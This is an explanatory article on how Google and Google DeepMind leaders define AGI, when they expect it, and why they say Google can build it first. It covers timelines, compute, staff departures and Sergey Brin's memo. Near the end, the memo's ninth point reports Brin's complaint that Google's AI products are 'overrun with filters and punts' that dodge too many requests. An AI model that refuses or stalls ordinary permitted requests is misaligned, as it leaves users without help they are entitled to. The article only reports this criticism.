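# Google and Google DeepMind leaders on winning the race to AGI

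## Who leads AI at Google, what Hassabis means by AGI and when he expects it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies trying to build one. Since early 2025, Google's AI leaders have spoken openly about when they expect AGI and why they think Google can build it first.

Most of Google's work towards AGI happens at Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy who later designed video games and then studied neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the business plan was first to solve intelligence, then to use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's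 best Go players. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. The merged lab builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. He is now the lab's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026) described the change as formalising his move from daily management to AGI strategy and science. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, runs it day to day. Google's *Featured authors* page lists him as senior vice president of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect of Google, and Sundar Pichai as chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Sergey Brin, who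 founded Google with Larry Page, has no executive title. He stepped back from daily work in late 2019 and later returned to work on Gemini. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Brin "has been in the weeds, programming".

### The definition

Hassabis gave his fullest account of AGI in May 2025, when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him and Brin on stage at Google I/O, the company's yearly developer conference (transcript in Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). Hassabis complained that people conflate two ideas. A machine that can do what a typical person does would matter a great deal for the economy and for products, he said, but he would call it "typical human intelligence". He keeps the term AGI for a harder, more theoretical standard: "what is the human brain, as an architecture, able to do?"

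Hassabis reasons that the brain is the only evidence that general intelligence is possible, so an AGI must be able to do everything the brain can. Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie had brains of the same basic design as everyone else's. In his view, a system must therefore match the range of what the best people in history did, rather than the abilities of one gifted person.

Hassabis said an AGI must also be consistent. Anyone using a chatbot in 2025 could find an obvious flaw within minutes, such as a school mathematics problem it got wrong or a simple game it could not play. Finding an obvious flaw in an AGI, he said, should take a team of experts a couple of months. In an April 2026 interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he called systems that lack this consistency "jagged intelligences", which are brilliant when a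 user words a question one way but wrong on elementary points when the wording changes slightly.

So the standard has a ceiling and a floor, and a system can reach one without the other. Hassabis usually defines AGI more briefly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and he usually attaches his dates to this shorter definition. It doesn't specify whether he means an average person's mind or Einstein's. But since he insists that his definition has never changed, it is fair to read the dates as referring to the strict standard of May 2025.

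### The Einstein test

Hassabis has long wanted a benchmark for the ceiling. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that existing systems could play Go at champion level but could not have invented Go, and he asked whether one could have produced relativity from the information Einstein had. The exchange is in Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. In 2026 he turned the question into a procedure, the "Einstein test":

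1. Pick a cutoff year shortly before one of Einstein's discoveries.
2. Gather what people had written by that year, and train an AI system on that material and nothing later.
3. Give the system no hints about what came next.
4. See whether it reaches Einstein's result by itself.

Hassabis's test has been reported in two versions. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he set the cutoff at 1911 when he spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The target in that version is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, from the newsletter The AI Corner, describes a version with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's work of 1905 as the target. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese technology report, lists what the system would have to derive: special relativity, the equation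 E = mc², and explanations of the photoelectric effect (light knocks electrons out of metal because it comes in packets) and Brownian motion (specks in water jitter because molecules strike them).

The choice of year affects how much the system would have to discover for itself. A system with a 1911 cutoff could read about special relativity and Einstein's first papers on gravity, and would need to finish a theory that he had already begun. A system with a 1901 cutoff would have to break with accepted physics in several places, and with less evidence than Einstein had, because his 1905 paper on light drew on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902.

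Either version would be awkward to run. Far less text survives from before 1901 than a modern training set contains, so a system might fail for lack of data rather than lack of ability. A modern preface in a scanned book could reveal the answer. The question could also reveal too much, since a physicist who asks the system to reconcile the laws of electromagnetism with those of motion has already given it part of Einstein's insight. And a pass wouldn't show how the system does at its weakest tasks, because it could derive relativity and still fail at a simple game.

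### When Google's leaders expect it

In October 2026 Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). News reports compare this estimate with his earlier, longer ones. For example, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and in May 2026 he expected it in 2030 or a little earlier. The May estimate comes from his interview in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). These three estimates get steadily shorter, but the trend is less regular when more of his statements are included and all are converted to calendar years.

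| When Hassabis spoke | His estimate | In calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably 3 to 5 years | Early 2028 to early 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| May 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Mid-2030 to mid-2035 | Kantrowitz |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Late 2030 to late 2035 | 24matins |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By April 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to 2030 | Axios |
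| May 2026, published in June | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

In January 2025, Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away, and four months later he said five to ten. His October 2026 range starts more than a year earlier than the May 2025 range and ends more than five years earlier, but it falls entirely within the January 2025 range, so his estimates show no steady trend toward earlier dates. Ranges that shift this much are probably rough impressions rather than the output of a model, and a change of a year or two between interviews carries little information.

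澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that Hassabis said "three to five years" at Stanford in June 2026. In the transcript he instead gives a date, 2030 plus or minus a year, which the transcription software printed as "20, 30 plus or minus a year". The reported range may have been calculated from that date, since 2029 and 2031 are three and five years after 2026. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, mentions in the same conversation that Hassabis had spoken at a big Google event earlier that week, so it took place in May, not June. In January 2026 Hassabis still seems to have held to a longer range. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he told Kantrowitz five to ten years, apparently in an interview from that month.

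His colleagues have mostly pointed to the same date. At I/O in May 2025, Kantrowitz asked Brin and Hassabis whether AGI would come before or after 2030. VentureBeat reported that Brin answered "Before" and Hassabis "Just after", and that Brin teased Hassabis for "sandbagging". Hassabis joked back that Brin only had to call for the advance, while he had to work out how to deliver it (Axios, *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, 2025). A month earlier, the lab's researchers had written in a 145-page paper on the dangers of AGI that it could arrive by 2030 (Nolan, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, 2025).

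The oldest forecast is Legg's. Around 2010, when few researchers took AGI seriously, he wrote blog posts that extrapolated the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. He and Hassabis estimated that AGI would take about twenty years, which again means 2030. Hassabis brought this up in an interview on the podcast 20VC dated 7 April 2026 (20VC, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, 2026). Asked whether his view had changed over time, he answered "Not really" and said the field was "pretty much on track" (transcript, *Demis Hassabis*). Six months later he was moving his forecast nearer and nearer.

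Hassabis said the main change in between was in agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions instead of answering one question. He told Axios in May 2026 that he had grown more confident the industry was on the right technical path. He also saw a "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make the engineers who build AI more productive, though the systems were not yet getting better on their own. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that by August, when he stepped back from running the lab, he was calling AGI "close at hand".

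Hassabis has a reason to name early dates for AGI, because he wants governments and economists to prepare for it. In May he said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of a new era that AGI would bring about, and he admitted to Axios that he picked such terms to be "a little bit provocative" and prompt those preparations. But he spent much of 2025 calling the talk of AGI overblown, and as late as April 2026 he said that AI was somewhat overhyped for the coming year.

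### How the dates compare with outside forecasts

Forecasters who don't run AI companies give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 poll of a panel on when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such a system arrives this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

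Hassabis expects AGI about two decades sooner than the panel expects its milestone, and the difference in milestones does not explain the gap. A system that met his strict standard could reliably do whatever the best human minds have done, so it ought to beat a very good accountant or lawyer as well. That makes his AGI at least as hard to build as the panel's milestone. The panel's condition makes the disagreement wider still, because anyone who doubts that the milestone will come this century would push the medians later.

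Recent experience favours Hassabis. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and always underestimated progress. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but on Todd's count the two passed that figure by July. Todd, more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but the best models had reached 94% by September.

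AGI may arrive a little after Hassabis's window and well before 2047. But Todd scored predictions that came due within a year and a half, on countable measures such as revenue and test scores, and Hassabis's floor is a different sort of target. Someone can badly underestimate the speed of progress on tests and still be right that the last gaps will take a long time to close. Hassabis himself has warned against reading too much into tests. According to 程, he regards high scores on standard tests as optimisation for narrow tasks.

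### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 supplied

A more direct check is to ask which abilities AI has gained since Hassabis called them missing. In January 2025 he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a distant goal into stages), long-term memory, consistency, and the ability to come up with new hypotheses instead of proving existing ones. In May he added more accurate world models (internal pictures of how physical things behave). By 2026 he was stressing continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends), which he told Kantrowitz (2026) "has not been cracked yet".

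By the end of autumn 2026, reasoning was no longer among the abilities AI lacked, at least in mathematics. That November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dated from 1859. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that underlies much of computing. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that multiplying two large n-by-n grids takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer.

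Invention is harder to judge. In May 2025, Hassabis said that solving a conjecture would not be enough, and that the system should propose one, or a new theory in physics. Proving the Riemann hypothesis does not meet that standard, because Bernhard Riemann proposed it. Matrix multiplication is better evidence of invention. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. The AI had to find a different value and prove it, which comes close to making its own conjecture. But people had been looking for that exponent for half a century, and nothing in these results matches Einstein's work in 1905, which answered questions that most physicists did not know they had.

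The proofs are almost no evidence of consistency, because a lab can discard any number of failed attempts before it publishes a success. Hassabis's minimum standard concerns a system's worst answers to easy questions. In September 2026 he, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI, and wrote that current systems still failed at some basic tasks, though "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

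Proving a theorem also doesn't show that a model has the remaining abilities on the list. A model learns nothing lasting from the proof; its developers have to train it again for that. Mathematics doesn't require an understanding of the physical world or plans that run over years. In April 2026, Hassabis still counted such planning among the things people can do and AI cannot. Progress in mathematics has greatly improved what AI does best, but most of its weaknesses remain.

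### AGI has already arrived, by some accounts

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declared that humanity had entered the AGI era when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to 程. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked how many years away AGI was and said he thought it was here now. He added that there was zero chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia by themselves. Later that month, Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had been achieved, Constantin reports.

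If Brockman is right, the race to AGI is over and Google did not win it, but by Hassabis's standard no one has reached AGI yet. Much of their disagreement comes from how they define AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is close to the economic milestone that Hassabis distinguished from AGI in May 2025. A system could meet the charter's definition while still being weak at some tasks and unable to make discoveries like Einstein's.

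Hassabis set out his strict definition of AGI more than a year before Brockman's announcement, and his demand for original hypotheses is older still. He therefore didn't raise the standard in response to the announcement, although a strict definition does help companies trying to catch up, while a loose one helps a company that thinks it is ahead. A practical weakness of his standard is that nobody has agreed to judge whether a system meets it. Brin acknowledged at I/O in 2025 that AGI is "a little bit of a spectrum" and "not a completely precise thing", and that several developers might be roughly in range at the same time.

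## Why Google's leaders say they are well placed: chips, researchers and reach

Brin suggested that several developers could get close to AGI at about the same time, so Google needs some advantage to be first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025, *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work*) reports that Brin named three at Stanford in December 2025: Google's years of neural network research, its custom AI chips and its data centres. "Very few have that scale," Brin said.

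Hassabis talks more about people and ideas. At Davos in January 2026, he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that Google DeepMind had invented "about 90% of the breakthroughs" behind the modern AI industry, according to a summary by Stellar Moments. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he gave Fortune a similar figure in February and called Google's talent "better than anywhere else in the world by a long way". But around the end of 2025, he told Axios that a frontier lab also needs world-class engineering and infrastructure, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*.

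On 5 August 2026, the day Google announced that Hassabis would stop running the lab, Pichai told staff that Google had the talent, compute and distribution to compete, Nolan reports. Distribution means access to the billions of people who already use Google's products. Google has all three, but it also needs them for other things, and it lost some of its talent in 2026.

### How a TPU works

Gemini runs on a neural network, a program that consists mostly of a huge collection of numbers called weights. To process text, the program turns it into lists of numbers and multiplies them by grids of weights, layer after layer. Each number in a layer's output takes one multiplication for every number in its input, so a layer that turns 10,000 numbers into another 10,000 needs 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. A large model repeats this kind of work many times for every word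 it writes.

An ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy on this task moving numbers to and from memory. The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google first used in 2015, cuts down on that traffic. Its core is a grid of thousands of small units, each able to do one multiplication and one addition at a time:

1. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one to each unit.
2. Input numbers enter along one side and move one unit across at every tick of the chip's clock.
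3. Each unit multiplies the passing number by its own weight, adds the product to a running total from the unit above, and sends the new total down.
4. The finished totals come out at the bottom.

The chip fetches each input number once and uses it in every column, while the weights stay in place for a long stream of inputs. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which most other AI companies use, also have circuits for multiplying matrices. But a GPU has to suit many customers and many kinds of program, whereas Google can design its chip around the models it expects to run.

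Designing its own chips can also save Google money, because a company that buys from Nvidia pays Nvidia's profit margin on every chip. Google pays outside firms to manufacture TPUs, but it avoids that margin, and it can plan the chips, networks and data centres together. The design work costs about the same however many chips Google orders, so the saving depends on volume. The eighth generation, which Alphabet (2026) presented to investors in June, has two chips, the 8t for training models and the 8i for running them.

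### How much compute reaches Gemini

Alphabet's capital spending was 91.4 billion dollars in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. For 2026 it first planned to spend 175 to 185 billion, and by July it had raised that range to 195 to 205 billion. It spent 51.4 billion in the third quarter alone, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI, by comparison, planned to spend about 50 billion dollars on compute in all of 2026.

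The research group Epoch AI publishes the best independent estimates of what this money has bought. It measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak speed at simple arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so one seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, more than any other company and roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. TPUs make up almost 4 million of that.

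Ownership is a poor guide to what an AI lab can use, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs had for research, training and running their models at the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
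| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but Google DeepMind probably had slightly less than OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. The estimated ranges for the two labs overlap so much that DeepMind may have been ahead. Epoch AI is unsure mainly because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips.

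DeepMind uses about 40% of Google's working compute, by a rough calculation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's total at about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, after allowing for the delay between buying chips and switching them on. DeepMind's part of that is 1.58 million, but the uncertainty in this figure means its share could be anywhere from 25% to 64%. The share includes running Gemini for users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and developing models in 2025. If DeepMind did the same, only about a fifth of Google's working compute went into developing new models.

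Much of the rest goes to Google Cloud, the division that rents computing to businesses. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, in February 2026, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said Cloud would get just over half of the company's machine-learning compute that year. Some of that compute runs Gemini for business customers, so Cloud's share overlaps with DeepMind's. Search, YouTube and advertising also use AI and need their own chips.

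### Renting and selling chips to rivals

Three of Google's four competitors in the table, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have signed cloud deals with it, and the fourth, SpaceX, rents computing capacity to Google. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic signed a "multi-gigawatt" expansion with Google in April 2026, which will take several years to build up. That expansion should eventually exceed OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, which was 1.9 gigawatts.

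Google has also begun to sell TPUs outright. On a July call transcribed in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Ashkenazi said that Google had delivered the first ones to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and expected to receive most of the revenue from existing sales agreements in 2027. In September Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, claimed that Google's chip business was already twice the size of a cloud rival's, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Google can give rented chips to its own researchers when a contract ends, but it can't do that with chips it has sold.

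Google has good reasons to rent chips to Anthropic, a rival. Income from Cloud helps pay for the data centres. The business made an operating profit of 8.8 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026 and had 514 billion dollars of contracted work still to deliver. Larger orders also spread the cost of designing each TPU. If Google turned Anthropic away, Anthropic could take more capacity from Amazon, its other main supplier. But during a shortage, renting chips to Anthropic leaves fewer for the Gemini team.

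The shortage lasted through much of 2026. Pichai predicted in February that Google would be short of supply all year. In April, he said Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand, according to Business Chief's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai Announces Record Earnings Quarter*. In July, Ashkenazi said Google would rent more capacity from other companies while it built its own.

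In July, Pichai said Google's first priority in dividing up its chips was to allocate "what we need to compete at the frontier" of AGI development, according to CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*. That leaves open how much DeepMind needs, and Google's divisions seem to have disagreed about it. In August, Reuters reported tension between Cloud and DeepMind over the limited supply of TPUs. Cai, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, cites a source who said Cloud's senior leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension. Kavukcuoglu had already been DeepMind's main contact with Cloud.

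Two of Cai's sources said the shortage had left coding and other areas with too few resources. They also blamed disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, so more chips might not have solved the problem. The sources were anonymous and Google declined to comment, but their account of a shortage matches what Pichai and Ashkenazi were telling investors.

Hassabis told Fortune in February that Google merged its two AI groups in 2023 partly because even Google didn't have enough compute for two frontier projects.

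### The research record

Google's researchers can fairly claim to have shaped modern AI. In 2017 a Google team introduced the transformer, a neural network design that lets a model relate each word in a passage to the others and process them in parallel during training. Almost every leading language model uses it, and the "T" in ChatGPT stands for "transformer". AlphaGo showed how well a system could play Go by combining neural networks with search and learning from its own games. AlphaFold solved the problem of predicting protein structures, which biologists had worked on for 50 years.

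Hassabis's 90% figure is harder to defend, since there is no agreed way to count breakthroughs. Some important ones came from elsewhere. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, came from the University of Toronto, and OpenAI did much to show how language models improve as they grow. Past discoveries also give Google little protection, since it published the transformer and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT.

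Hassabis has a better argument about the future. He thinks AGI may need new ideas as well as larger versions of current models, and in interview remarks published by CMSWire he said Google's "deep and rich research bench" lets it pursue both "with maximum force". If new ideas are needed, a lab with many kinds of researcher is more likely to find them than one that concentrates on a single approach, as long as those researchers stay.

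### The departures of 2026

Many of Google's best-known researchers left. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) describes the first departures. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, founded his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and one of Gemini's leaders, announced that he was joining OpenAI. Days later, John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday.

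Four more senior people left in August to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit). TechRepublic's *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* names them as Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean and Vinyals were the original technical co-leads of Gemini, Google's main AI project. Including Shazeer, three of the project's leaders left within about two months.

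Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly given a reason for leaving when Kahn wrote about them in June. Kahn mostly dismisses money as a motive. Shazeer was already very rich, because Google had reportedly paid 2.7 billion dollars in 2024 to license technology from his start-up, Character.ai, and bring him back. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times and doubted that he would leave unless he thought the scientific opportunity at Anthropic was better. That is an informed guess, but if true it would be bad news for Google, because DeepMind is best known for its science. Shazeer's reason for leaving Google the first time is clearer. He had helped build a chatbot there in 2021 and was frustrated that the company was slow to turn it into a product.

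Pichai told staff that Dean wanted "to try something new" after 27 years, and that Discovery Loop would work on speeding up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is investing in the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), so it may still benefit from what Dean and his colleagues find. It can't expect the same benefit from the work of Shazeer and Jumper, who are now at its closest competitors.

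Google still employs a great many AI researchers, so a few famous names are a crude measure of its lab. But the August departures are directly relevant to Hassabis's argument about breadth, because three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to those teams, and some employees feared that commercial work would crowd them out. If it does, Google will have fewer people working on the new ideas that Hassabis thinks AGI may require.

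### Money and reach

Google can pay for AI out of its existing business. Alphabet's operations brought in 164.7 billion dollars of cash in 2025. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) argues that this may now be Hassabis's biggest advantage, because DeepMind doesn't have to prepare for a stock market listing while it competes. But according to Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, he and Suleyman once persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge a billion dollars towards making DeepMind independent, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree.

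Google now depends on investors for part of the build-out, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet made a profit of 26.2 billion dollars, but its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by 9.1 billion. Spending had also exceeded operating cash in the second quarter. Alphabet raised 28.7 billion dollars from new notes and 12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, Rijo reports. It is in no danger of running out of money, since it held 242.5 billion dollars in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. Being listed already can also hurt Google's recruitment, because OpenAI and Anthropic can offer staff shares before a stock market launch.

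Google also has wide reach. Alphabet said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from about 750 million at the end of 2025. Apple is building its next generation of models on Gemini technology, and the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio is offering more than 500 million customers an 18-month free trial of Gemini products. These users bring in revenue and show Google where its models fail, but serving them takes chips that could otherwise train the next model. OpenAI also built an audience of around a billion without owning a search engine or a phone operating system.

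Kahn suggests that reach could weaken Google's drive to be first. ChatGPT at first seemed to threaten Google's search business, but Google survived. Kahn writes that as long as Google's models roughly match other companies', its distribution will probably be enough for it to survive, so it can play "not to lose". The Decoder similarly argues that a frontier model probably matters for the AGI race but less for everyday use of Google's products. Pichai reports strong demand for Gemini Flash, a cheaper line of models.

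This is a good argument that Google will remain a successful company but a weak one that it will build AGI first, since a company content to match its rivals has to let one of them get there before it. Kahn adds that such a culture is unlikely to attract or keep the best researchers, and that Hassabis, whom he calls "relentlessly competitive", never wants to play that way.

Six weeks after Kahn wrote that, Hassabis gave up daily control of the lab. According to Cai, Kavukcuoglu is known within Google for paying more attention to commercial products. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle brought DeepMind closer to the rest of the company. These changes might favour the cautious strategy. But Brin, who backed Kavukcuoglu, was pressing staff to catch up with the frontier, and employees heard at a meeting the day after the announcement that Google meant to retake the lead.

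## How Brin wants to win, and what coming first would mean

Brin had been telling staff to speed up long before the reshuffle of August 2026. In late February 2025 he wrote to Gemini staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google had all the ingredients to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. The New York Times reported the memo, and The Verge published the full text in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*.

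### The nine points of the memo

1. Code: this "matters most", because Brin expected AGI to arrive when AI improves itself, at first with a lot of human help. Gemini had to work well on Google's own code, and staff had to use it.
2. Productivity: about 60 hours a week is "the sweet spot". People who work far more can burn out, and the few who do the bare minimum demoralise everyone else.
3. Location: people working on the same thing should sit together, in the office at least every weekday, with few reporting lines across countries, cities or buildings.
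4. Organisation: every group needs clear responsibilities, and its managers and technical leaders should run it together.
5. Simplicity: if a well-worded prompt does the job, nobody should train a separate model for it.
6. Excellence: everything should work, down to internal dashboards and messages.
7. Speed: nobody should have to wait 20 minutes to run a bit of Python on Borg, the system that runs jobs across Google's data centres.
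8. Small-scale experiments: teams should test many ideas cheaply and then see which ones gain as they grow.
9. "No punting": Google's products are "overrun with filters and punts", meaning that they dodge too many requests, and Google should trust its users.

In his point about simplicity, Brin named LoRA (low-rank adaptation) as a complication to avoid, because he wanted "one recipe and one model". LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on for one task. For a layer with a 10,000-by-10,000 grid of weights W, it uses W + BA instead, where B has 10,000 rows and r columns and A has r rows and 10,000 columns. If r is 8, engineers train 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million. This takes less computation, but a company with dozens of add-ons has to maintain them all and usually has to retrain them when the main model changes.

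He complained of "checkpoint sniping" in small-scale experiments. A training run saves many versions of a model, and a team can pick whichever scores best on a test. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. The best score will be about a point and a half above the average, even though that version is no better than the others. An idea that helps a small model and helps a larger one more is much less likely to be a fluke.

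Ma (2025) notes in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* that the memo did not change Google's attendance policy, which required at least three days a week in the office. The Verge found it remarkable that the message came from Brin, a board member with no executive job, and not from Hassabis, who ran the lab. Some employees found it ironic that Brin was recommending what amounted to 12-hour days when he and Page had retired in 2019, just before the AI boom, and arguably left Google without direction.

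### Do 60-hour weeks work?

Brin offered his own experience as evidence for the 60-hour week. The best-known research on working hours and output, the economist John Pencavel's *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), analysed records of British munitions workers, most of them women, from the First World War. Their weekly output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and workers working 70 hours produced little more than those working 56.

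On those figures, a 60-hour week is past the point where extra hours add much output. It could still make sense in a race, where a lab may care more about total output than output per hour, but "sweet spot" would then be too generous a term. Research also differs from making shells. A scientist may have a useful idea on a Sunday walk, and a tired one can waste weeks of computing on a badly designed experiment. So the study is a reason to doubt Brin's number, but it doesn't show what the right number is for an AI lab.

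Weekly output figures also don't capture people who wear out or leave. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind engineer described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". The engineer said that constant crunch "usually doesn't work that well" and that people burn out. Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. Brin had also warned about burnout, but only for people working more than 60 hours a week.

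### From coding to self-improvement

Brin gives his theory of how to win in the memo's first point. AI researchers test ideas by writing and running code. A model that codes well lets them test more ideas, some of which make the next model better, including at coding. A lab that repeats this cycle faster than its rivals should pull ahead. This is why Brin wanted Gemini to work on Google's own software as well as on customers' problems.

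But coding is only part of research. Suppose it takes 40% of the time on a project. Even if AI cut that to nothing, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast. Speeding it up further would require AI to choose experiments and judge the results too, and the experiments would still have to wait for chips.

Hassabis has been more doubtful than Brin about how far the loop can go. In May 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had started from random play and taught itself chess or Go in under 24 hours. But he said the real world is "far messier" than games, which have clear rules. *The Cautious Optimist* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of his January 2026 Davos panel, reports his view that AGI depends on more than automating code, because forming and checking hypotheses in the natural sciences remains hard. He regarded it as an open question whether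 the loop could close without a person in it.

Brin's definition of AGI explains some of this difference. At an event at AGI House in June 2026, he said he thought of AGI as AI that "can actually improve itself", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*. He added that people who define it as doing anything a person can do were probably "more correct". A lab could reach Brin's AGI with a system that is excellent at machine learning but very bad at physical tasks such as cooking. Hassabis would see that system as a fast route to AGI, but wouldn't call it AGI until it had also mastered the physical world.

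### Brin's second push

One of Nolan's sources, a DeepMind engineer, said that Google failed to prioritise coding in the summer of 2025, a few months after Brin's memo had put it first. The company was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat.

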